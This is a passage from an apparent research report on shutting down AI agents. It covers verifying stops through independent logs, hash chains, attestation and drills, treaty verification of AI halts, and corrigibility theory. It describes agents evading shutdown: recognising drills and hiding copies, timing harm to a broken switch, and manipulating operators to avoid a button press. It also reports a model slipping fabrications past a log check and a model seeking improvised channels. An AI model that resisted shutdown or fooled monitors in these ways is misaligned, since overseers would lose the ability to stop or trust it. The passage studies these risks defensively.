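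Physical equipment can't undo its last movement. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. If a robot arm is holding a heavy part above a worker, cutting the power could drop it. In chemical plants, Perez explains, trained operators have to follow an ordered sequence to stop safely, and the law requires them to make the halt itself safe.

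An AI system that controls equipment therefore needs a switch that takes away the AI's control but leaves the equipment powered. When the AI's permission runs out, the gate rejects its commands and a conventional controller takes over. This controller only lowers the arm or brings the vehicle to the roadside, using a procedure that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. The AI shouldn't carry out the procedure, because its behaviour may be the reason for the stop. The controller also needs its own sensors, or at least sensors that the AI can't alter.

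Safe shutdown can be harder still in clinical work, because the patient's needs change while the system is off. Suppose an AI system adjusts the rate at which a pump delivers a drug. Stopping the pump might harm the patient within minutes, and leaving it at the last rate might harm her within hours. The hospital could choose in advance a rate that is safe for a limited time. When the AI loses its permission, the pump would switch to that rate and sound an alarm, and a nurse would have to take over before that time ran out.

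That requires enough nurses who still know how to do the job by hand. If an AI system sorts 200 referrals an hour and the staff can manage 50, a shutdown adds 150 to the backlog every hour. The hospital can reduce the harm by stopping the system one department at a time when the fault allows, and by deciding beforehand which referrals staff will read first. It also has to keep paying for staff and practice that it may rarely need, which reduces the savings it bought the system for.

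## How can anyone verify a shutdown, and test a switch that is rarely used?

Suppose the invoice company has shut down its agent, and the finance director asks whether anything is still running. To answer "no" correctly, the administrator must rule out everything that could still be running, including any sub-agent, and no single observation can do that. The administrator can check everything on a list of what might be running, but the answer is reliable only if the list is complete, as OpenAI's stray checkpoint showed in July.

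Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no sound rule can decide a claim from a set of records if two histories would leave exactly those records and the claim is true in one and false in the other. For example, if an unlisted sub-agent leaves no trace in the logs that an administrator reads, reading them more carefully won't reveal it. She needs a record that would have shown the sub-agent, written by something outside the agent's control.

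A shutdown is also easier to verify when the claim about it is narrow. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The agent is off" doesn't meet these conditions, but "Between 14:25 and 15:00, the payment service accepted no request from this run's credentials" does if the payment service logs every request and the administrator knows which credentials the run had.

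She can improve the list by compiling it from several sources. The harness records which sub-agents it started, the identity service records which tokens it issued, and the cloud bill shows which machines incurred charges that afternoon. A machine on the bill but not in the harness's list needs an explanation.

### Grades of evidence

The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest, based on how hard it would be for a system that is still running to fake it.

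| Evidence | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The model produced a message about stopping | Everything the agent got wrong, left out or made up |
| The controller's acknowledgement | The order arrived and the controller acted on it | Processes that survived, and anything the controller didn't know about |
| Independent network, computing and power readings | Activity ended at the points measured | Dormant jobs, and activity elsewhere |
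| Failed attempts to use revoked credentials | A particular service now rejects a particular credential | Other credentials, and services that nobody tried |
| Physical inspection | These machines are off or disconnected | Copies in other places, and a restart after the inspector leaves |

*Task-State Governance* (2026) argues that agents report success prematurely because they mistake announcing completion for changing something in the world. It proposes a separate verifier that checks fresh screenshots for visible evidence of a change. Verifying a shutdown requires the same before-and-after comparison. A quiet network at 14:30 is weak evidence that the agent has stopped if the network was also quiet at 14:10, when the agent was busy.

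Testing a revoked credential also requires a control. If the payment service rejects the old token, the revocation may have worked, or the service may be rejecting all tokens. To tell which, the tester should send the same harmless request with a valid token and check that it succeeds.

Strong evidence of a shutdown can cover only part of a system. An inspector who sees an unplugged server has strong evidence that the server is off, but still doesn't know whether the scheduler in another building is running. A check can also come too early. The nightly payment job produces no traffic until 02:00, so the administrator has to examine the schedule or keep watching until after then.

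### A verifier with its own evidence

Lu's independent verifier needs evidence and criteria that neither the agents nor the control under test can alter. If the shutdown controller supplies the list of processes to check, it can pass by leaving one out, even if only because of a bug. The company should therefore write the criteria beforehand and store them where the controller can't change them. Lu would also record the configuration tested and repeat the check whenever a change to the environment could affect the control.

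*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. An agent's records can have gaps even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects some model replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the resulting records looked complete.

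The researchers added a second recorder outside the harness. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this log with the harness's own record. Anything only in the outside log was an omission from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record was a possible fabrication. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, and its check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. People who read the harness's records without the outside log did much worse. By majority vote among three readers, they flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

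Watching only the model's traffic would not have been enough. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the traffic log, so that log recorded a pass. The process log exposed the change in all 11 cases because it held the failed test's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends.

The same arrangement could show whether an agent made any calls after a stop, if the agent could not bypass the recorder. Dai and colleagues enforced this in their main test by making a logging relay the only way out of the agent's network. Their runs lasted at most seven minutes, and they assumed that whoever ran the sandbox was honest.

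### What a hash chain can prove

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the logs since. A common safeguard is a *hash chain*. A hash function, H, turns any input into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the input changes the fingerprint, and finding a different input with the same fingerprint is impractical. Each log entry gets a fingerprint computed from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

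*h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)*

Here is a log with three entries. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Event | h(i−1) | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:20:05 Stop ordered | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:20:11 Token revoked | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | 14:22:40 Last sub-agent ended | b05a | 2f93 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to 14:20:06 to make the response look quicker. The entry's fingerprint is no longer b05a, so the chain breaks. A forger who controls the whole log can repair the break by recomputing the second and third fingerprints, but the last one will no longer be 2f93. An auditor who received 2f93 before the change will notice the difference. Without an outside copy, nobody can detect a complete rewrite, which *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges is true of its own log.

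Cutting off the end of a log is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) therefore lets a verifier check the log against a final fingerprint and an entry count, both stored elsewhere.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts the outside copy on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it. The system publishes one 32-byte fingerprint per batch of events, which cost $2.30 per 100,000 events with 100 events in a batch. An attacker who takes over the machine can still tamper with entries made since the last publication, so a shutdown controller should publish a fingerprint as soon as it receives a stop order.

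A hash chain reveals changes made to entries after they were written, but not entries that were false from the start or never written. If the controller records "last sub-agent ended" while the sub-agent is still running, every fingerprint will still match. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness omit a reply from its record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but the outside recorder detected every fault.

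### Hardware attestation

*Attestation* lets a machine prove what software it has loaded. The verifier sends a random number to a chip in the machine. The chip signs that number and a fingerprint of the loaded software with a private key that never leaves the hardware, then sends back the result. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer, and the signature shows that the answer came from a chip with the right key.

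Attestation can't prove that a chip is off, because a chip that is off can't sign anything. A chip that doesn't respond may be off, disconnected or hidden. Attestation is more useful for proving what has replaced the agent, for example that a server has restarted with a clean system that contains no agent software. Even then, the fingerprint covers only what the machine loaded at startup, and an approved program may later run something harmful. Attestation also covers only the machines that the verifier knows about.

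On-chip verification also depends on the people who made the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems, and treat checking a finished chip against its published design as an open research problem. Using the activity counters already in chips would be cheaper. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counts its operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such counters the weakest option against an adversary, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

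### What an auditor needs after a stop

An auditor who arrives a month after a shutdown should find seven things on record. The table lists them for a well-run shutdown of the invoice agent.

| Item | Example | Who should write the record |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the stop, and why | The accountant on duty, after finding forged invoices | The login system, with the accountant's reason |
| When | 14:20:05 | The controller, on a clock shared with the other systems |
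| Scope | Main agent, two sub-agents, backup job, nightly job, one token | The controller, from a list that the agents can't edit |
| Each acknowledgement | Scheduler at 14:20:08, identity service at 14:20:11, both host machines by 14:22:40 | Each component separately |
| Independent confirmation | Last accepted request at 14:20:10, old token rejected at 14:25, no payments at 02:00 | The payment service and the bank |
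| Residual activity found | One supplier's bank details changed at 14:20:10, forged invoices still marked as approved | The investigators |
| Approval to restart | Two named reviewers, after correcting the records | A system that the agent can't write to |

If a record is missing, the auditor should leave the question open and say what evidence would have settled it. Zhao gives the example of a permissions log lost when a company moved its storage. The auditor can report the loss as a record-keeping failure but can't infer from it that nobody gave permission.

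Approval to restart needs particular care, because a click in the agent's own chat window leaves only a record that the agent's software wrote. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a signed record with two parts: the system's evidence about the halt, and a named person's decision, reason and scope. That person's signature covers both parts, so the system can't forge the approval and the person can't later change the evidence unnoticed. The signature doesn't ensure that the decision is wise, and anyone who steals the key can sign with it. Requiring two people's signatures helps protect against theft. In Fernandez's tests, all 2,000 attempts with one stolen key failed.

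### What successful drills prove

Records of real shutdowns will be scarce if the switch is rarely used, so most of the evidence has to come from drills. Suppose a switch fails with probability *p* each time. The chance that it passes *n* independent drills is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

After 20 drills without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the switch's failure rate is about 14%. A switch that fails one time in seven would still pass all 20 drills about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

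One failure in 20 drills raises the bound to about 22%. If engineers then repair the fault, the company should be cautious about counting the earlier drills, because they tested a slightly different system.

The formula assumes that drills are independent, the chance of failure stays the same, and drills resemble real emergencies. Three hundred repetitions of one script in one afternoon mostly test the same case, and Cloudflare's switch failed on a case that nobody had tried. Drills should therefore vary the agent, the staff on duty and what is already broken, such as the network or the usual login system. The company can automate hundreds of software tests with disposable agents, but these won't show whether the accountant would give the order.

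A drill can also test the search for leftovers. An organiser might plant a harmless sub-agent, a scheduled job and a live token without telling the responders, then count how many they find. If they find all 20 planted items, the upper bound on their miss rate is 14% by the same formula, assuming that real leftovers are no harder to find. Zhao suggests a similar test for auditors, with planted violations and deliberately deleted records, though nobody has yet run it. Auditors would earn points for answering "undecidable" when the evidence was missing.

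### How often to test

Some faults appear between drills and stay hidden until someone needs the switch. If they arise at an average rate of λ a year and the company tests every *T* years, the switch is broken for this fraction of the time:

*1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)*

For a fault that arises once every two years on average, λ is 0.5. The switch is then broken about 21% of the time with yearly tests, 6% with quarterly tests and 2% with monthly tests. The chance that it is broken grows between tests, reaching 39% just before a yearly test.

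This calculation assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, that each test finds any fault present and that engineers repair it at once. Updates often introduce software faults, so the company should also test after every relevant change, as Knight Capital failed to do. Testing more often won't reveal a fault that the test can't detect. The disruption from frequent drills may be modest. If each monthly drill interrupts the service for ten minutes, the company loses two hours of service a year.

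### When the system can recognise a drill

All these figures are calculated as if failures were random. But an agent could stop whenever it recognises a drill and start a hidden copy of itself when it judges the order to be real. It would pass 3,000 drills and still defeat the switch in an emergency. The formula would give a bound of 0.1%, which would hold only for drills.

The share of time a switch is broken is also a less reliable measure of risk when the AI system is adversarial. A switch that is broken 2% of the time has a 2% chance of failing in an emergency only if the timing of the emergency is unrelated to whether the switch works. An agent that could see the switch's status might wait until it was broken before causing harm.

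Keeping information from the agent helps. Lu proposes *silent monitoring*, in which a monitor collects records through a one-way channel and sends its findings to people or authorised controls, never to the agent. The company could also end ordinary jobs with the mechanism it would use in an emergency. This would test the switch often and leave the agent with less information to tell an emergency stop from a routine one.

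But the better protection is to test the parts that don't depend on the agent's behaviour. Once the payment service rejects a token, the agent can't pay with it, even if it treated the revocation as a drill. Skilled people and other AI systems should then try to defeat those parts, with full knowledge of the design. If one attack works, the company has found a flaw to repair and shouldn't average that result with a hundred failed attacks.

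### Proving a halt to a rival

The invoice company can search its own systems, but a government that wants to confirm that a rival has halted AI development has no such access and must expect attempts to deceive it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, rates the readiness of tools for verifying one. It finds no technological hurdle to inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously or confirming that a chip factory has closed. It gives a low rating to built-in hardware for monitoring or restricting chips, which means that the tools lack even working prototypes. According to the paper, shutdown would be fairly straightforward if a dangerous system ran only in data centres, but it is doubtful that anyone could stop one that had spread across personal computers.

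A complete shutdown is the simplest kind to verify, because chips without power can't compute. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could confirm it from a site's power draw, if they also knew about any backup generators, or perhaps from thermal images. If only some servers had to be off, cameras or visits could confirm which ones were.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that uses shutdown as a fallback when inspectors can't verify that chips are doing only permitted work. The operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would have to keep verifying that they stayed off. So that inspectors know which chips exist, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power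 than 16 H100 chips and place it in a declared facility. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction.

Verification is weakest for hardware that a country doesn't declare. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites and other methods can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, if nobody is hiding them. If someone is actively hiding them, they can't rule out undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The satellite limit rests on a single analysis, whose classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container and looks much like other commercial equipment. A search of public information traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI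 chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

A partial halt is harder to check, even at a declared site. If a treaty bans training but lets companies keep serving existing models, inspectors have to distinguish two activities that both use power, often on the same chips. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Researchers have since begun to collect data for such tests. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) draws on 930 genuine and 680 adversarial power recordings from an AI chip, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings in which training is hidden inside declared serving.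 A single meter for a whole building gives a coarser signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that power supplies and storage between the chips and the meter can alter the pattern that reaches it.

Rivals also have to agree on whose instruments to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps would record fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. The design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust, but it is still a proposal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a low-technology option that already looks practical, in which staff carry a live camera through a data centre while a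 remote auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can ask them to hold up a code to show that the video is live, and to open randomly chosen servers so that the serial numbers can be checked against the records.

People may notice violations that technical monitoring misses. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of verification, three of them technical and three based on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, so the human layers could be ready sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A halt on research would depend heavily on the human layers, because work on a better algorithm may not show up in power readings. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 candidate methods, including search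 warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable.

Verification has to continue for as long as the halt does, and it may get harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. A secret project would then need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can hold for 18.9 months, and verified safety research on both sides and cheaper monitoring extend this to as much as 31.8 months. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the possible extension is a reason to invest in cheaper monitoring before a halt begins.

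### What disclosure costs

Every method here requires someone to reveal information. Logs may contain customers' data and trade secrets, and inspectors who can examine chips may also be able to steal models. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest requiring several parties' approval for any tool that can enforce a rule as well as check it.

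Cryptography can reduce how much an auditor has to see. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the operator encrypts each event separately, so it can give an auditor the keys to, for example, only three events out of a thousand. Fingerprints published on a blockchain prove that those three are unaltered. The auditor, not the operator, should choose which events to open. But the operator still has to cooperate, since publishing the fingerprints doesn't oblige it to hand over the data.

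Publishing a switch's design helps attackers find its weak points, but also helps defenders find them first. Dai and colleagues gave a model their checking rules and some of the outside log, and asked it to slip one fabrication past the check in each of 50 records. It succeeded 35 times, always by reusing a genuine sentence. After a one-line repair, it failed in all 50 attempts, even though the researchers had told it about the repair.

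Drills, however, depend partly on surprise. If their scripts, transcripts and schedules are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then learn to recognise a drill. Developers can try to filter this material out, but copies and discussions of it spread. An operator can reasonably publish how many drills it ran, what kinds of failure they covered, the criteria for passing and every failed drill. It can share the scripts, dates and planted leftovers with an independent auditor in confidence, and should replace them regularly in case they leak.

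## Would a rational AI system accept being shut down?

An agent that stopped in every drill but hid a copy of itself in a real emergency would need a reason to avoid shutdown. Since at least 2008, theorists have argued that almost any goal would give it one. If they are right, a system could resist shutdown without malice or a survival instinct.

Most of this work concerns agents that are *rational* in the economist's sense. Such an agent gives each outcome a number, its *utility*, and chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. Real systems may not work this way. Neth (2025) acknowledges in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The theory can show which incentives a design would create, but tests such as *ShutdownMod*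 are needed to find out what a particular model does.

### Why most goals favour staying on

If the invoice company tells its agent to process as many invoices as it can, staying on serves that goal, because the agent can't process any once it is off. Staying on would serve almost any other goal too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Self-preservation is then an *instrumental* goal, which the agent pursues only as a means to something else.

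The same reasoning applies to changes in the goal itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent has a reason to stop its programmers from correcting its goal, even if it knows they meant to give it a different one. The agent judges the correction by its current goal, and by that standard the correction makes things worse.

This argument shows that staying on is usually useful, but an agent may have other goals that give it reason not to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that one such goal could be respecting people's wishes. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI threatens human survival because nobody could switch it off. That claim holds only if agents would resist even when staying on would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would prevent them from achieving many of the goals they might have.

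Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a mathematical version of the argument in 2023. They assumed that training determines a system's behaviour only in situations it has met, and that every set of rewards consistent with the training is equally likely. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of those sets favour continuing. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, arguing that someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one.

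The objection is a good one because trained systems carry lessons over to new cases. But they also carry over bad habits. OpenAI's research model, for example, looked for improvised channels in one test environment after another. An operator who can't inspect a system's goals should therefore treat resistance as possible, without assuming that every capable system will resist.

### Corrigibility and the indifferent agent

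For Soares and colleagues, corrigibility involves more than accepting correction without resistance or manipulation. A corrigible agent also tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and keeps itself correctable as it changes. To make the problem manageable, they considered an agent with a single shutdown button and asked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
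2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down when told to is the obvious method, but it can give the agent a reason to prevent the order if the reward is too small, or to provoke it if the reward is too large. Suppose the invoice agent expects 50 points from carrying on and 5 from an ordered shutdown, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. Its expected utility is 27.5. If it could send a misleading report that lowers the value of its work to 48 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected utility would rise to 43.7, so it would send the report. If shutdown earned 80 points instead, the agent would gain from a press and might do damage to bring one about.

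Penalizing an AI system for deception doesn't remove its incentive to influence its programmers. Soares and colleagues argue that the system would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception had missed. They compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

*Utility indifference* tries to remove the incentive itself. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard watching over an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI with ordinary motives might try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so he considered one that was indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives a compensating term, *f*, whenever someone presses the button:

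*f = (value expected if nobody presses) − (value expected from shutting down)*

For the invoice agent, *f* is 50 − 5 = 45, so it values shutdown at 50, the same as carrying on. The misleading report now only leaves it 2 points worse off, because both outcomes would be worth 48.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this design. The first concerns agents that create other agents. Suppose an agent on a building site is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do that work, because *f* compensates it for anything that goes wrong in a shutdown. It may therefore leave behind machines that nobody can stop.

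The second fault is that the agent gains by making bad news trigger the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it averages 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10 points, and *f* makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. With higher stakes, it could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

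It is also unclear what "shut down" should mean for an agent in the middle of a building project. Halting abruptly could be dangerous, but dismantling everything the agent has started could keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution yet met all five conditions.

Later designs deal with some of these faults. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer whose key parts the agent has an incentive to protect. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman acknowledges that an attacker might be strong enough to break the layer.

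*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the system's goal. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than cause harm. Soares and colleagues worried that a system without access to its own shutdown button would manipulate or threaten people until they pressed it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious. An operator would still have to keep the system from reaching the button for as long as it was supposed to work.

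### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what she wants. The robot can take a proposed action at once, bypassing her, switch itself off, or defer by telling her the plan and giving her a chance to press the off switch. Switching off has a utility of 0.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If she always judges correctly, she will let the good action through and stop the bad one:

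*acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2*

*deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6*

Deferring is the best move because the person's decision gives the robot information it didn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring to her is never worse than acting immediately or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. This depends on her judgement determining whether the switch is pressed. If the switch went off at random, deferring could never beat the better of the other two options.

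People also make mistakes. Suppose the robot is now 95% sure that the action is worth +10, and the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time:

*acting = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5*

*deferring = 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.4*

The robot therefore overrides her. As the table shows, this takes both a confident robot and a fallible human.

| Chance that the action is good | Human error | Acting | Switching itself off | Deferring | Best move |
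|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | −2 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 | Defer |
| 95% | None | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | Defer |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 | Act |

In the 95% case, the robot stops deferring once the error rate exceeds about 9.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that overriding a human can be right. They say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the system itself estimates how reliable the human is and how sure it can be of its own plan, so an overconfident system could override a competent operator.

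*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is fallible, a system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But a designer can't solve the problem by making the system as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is less useful to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

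### When the system has the wrong model

The off-switch game assumes that the person's true values are among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when they aren't. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a broader framework in which a system learns what a person values from her behavior.

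In Carey's example, a programming error gives the system the wrong sign on part of the person's reward function in 10% of cases. Half the time, her preferences make one of the available actions disastrous. So in 5% of runs, a faulty system counts a loss of 50 points as a gain. It ignores her instruction to shut down because it calculates that stopping isn't the better choice under any preferences she could have. These runs lower the average by 2.5 points. No run can gain more than 2 points, so the system loses value on average whatever instructions she gives.

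Carey then hard-codes the system to obey the shutdown command, whatever it believes about the person's preferences. She can now tell it to take a safe option worth 1 point, and shut it down if it disobeys. This earns 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty system can avoid the state in which the button works, the average becomes negative again. Making the system indifferent to shutdown once it reaches that state doesn't reliably help, because it would still avoid the state if it could gain even a trivial amount by doing so, for example by reusing the button's parts for something else.

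Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". People need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong, and the error may be in the beliefs meant to make the system defer. Checking that one small module works is also easier than checking everything the system believes about human values.

Neth accepts the game's general approach but questions its assumption that the system values learning. A system designed to be especially careful about worst cases may avoid information because it gives extra weight to the risk that the evidence is misleading. Neth also questions the assumption that the human's answer reveals what she wants.

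In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob decides whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and people misspeak and mislead one another more often than that.

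Rob could also listen to Alice's answer and then ignore it. According to the theory of information, a rational agent should want to hear free evidence, but that doesn't mean it will obey Alice. Whether Rob obeys depends on its *prior*, which is what it believed beforehand. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values exactly, but Neth argues that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

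*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a system knows things the human doesn't, it may have new incentives to disable its off switch, even if the human is perfectly rational. Simple measures such as telling the human more or the system less can backfire.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what a system can learn by watching people. If the same behaviour would be best under two different goals, the system can't be certain from that behaviour which goal the person has, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, an accountant might pause the invoice agent because she suspects forgery or because she wants to correct an address. If the agent has to know why she paused it, she needs a way to tell it.

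### A switch that sometimes fails

In all these versions of the game, a press works unless the system has disabled or bypassed the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't consider a switch that is simply unreliable, but their game is easy to extend. Return to the first case, with a perfect human and a 60% chance that the action is good, and suppose that each press fails with probability *q*. The human presses only when the action is bad, which happens 40% of the time. If the press fails, the bad action goes ahead and costs 20:

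*deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × q × (−20) = 6 − 8q*

With a perfect switch, deferring is worth 6, as before. If half of all presses fail (*q* = 0.5), it is worth 2. Once *q* exceeds 0.75, deferring is worth less than 0, and a rational system that knows this will switch itself off instead, which is safe but makes it useless. If the system wrongly believes that the switch works, it will defer anyway, and some bad actions will go ahead even though it was willing to stop.

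A confident system may override the human if the switch is unreliable. If the action is good with probability 0.95 and the human is perfect, deferring is worth 9.5 − *q* and acting is worth 8.5, so deferring gains only 1 − *q*. If waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by 0.3 points, the system will act without asking once *q* exceeds 0.7. The incentive to defer depends on the human's ability to stop a bad action, so a switch that doesn't work also weakens that incentive.

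### How interruptions affect learning

A system may also learn to avoid shutdown through experience. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn more reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner would rather it brought the boxes in.

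Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choices with other ones, such as standing still. Whether this distorts learning depends on how the agent updates its estimate of an action's value. Two standard methods use these targets, where γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards:

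*Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action*

*Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken*

If an interruption forces the agent to stand still, Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the agent had taken the best available action. Sarsa uses the forced action instead, so the agent learns to assign a lower value to places where people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning in a small world with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can stay put and earn 0.9 a step, worth 1.8 in total, or take a route that earns 1 a step, worth 2. The better route passes through a place where an interruption can force a move that earns nothing. If interruptions take effect there at least half the time, the route is worth no more than 1.75 to an agent that counts them. Sarsa therefore learns to stay put, which keeps it away from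 the place where people could interrupt it. Q-learning still learns in the limit that the route is worth 2. A small change gives Sarsa the same property. When someone interrupts the agent, the modified version updates its estimate with an action it would have chosen itself.

These results assume that the reward function is correct, that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The last condition conflicts with a reliable switch, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place can't learn what would have happened next. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some presses fail during learning, with a failure rate that shrinks towards zero. They prove, for example, that a failure rate of *c*/log *t* at step *t* is sufficient. With *c* at its maximum of 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller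 *c* makes the switch more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to learn. They leave open whether the failure rate could shrink faster.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. These include the methods developers commonly use to train language models with rewards, so the paper's proof for Q-learning does not carry over to today's agents.

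Scheduled interruptions are a separate problem. An agent that expects to be shut down for an hour every night at 02:00 should prepare for it, for example by not starting a long payment run at 01:55, so it can't behave as if no interruption were coming. An agent that ignores interruptions also has no particular reason to keep the stop button working.

### Preferences that ignore how long a run lasts

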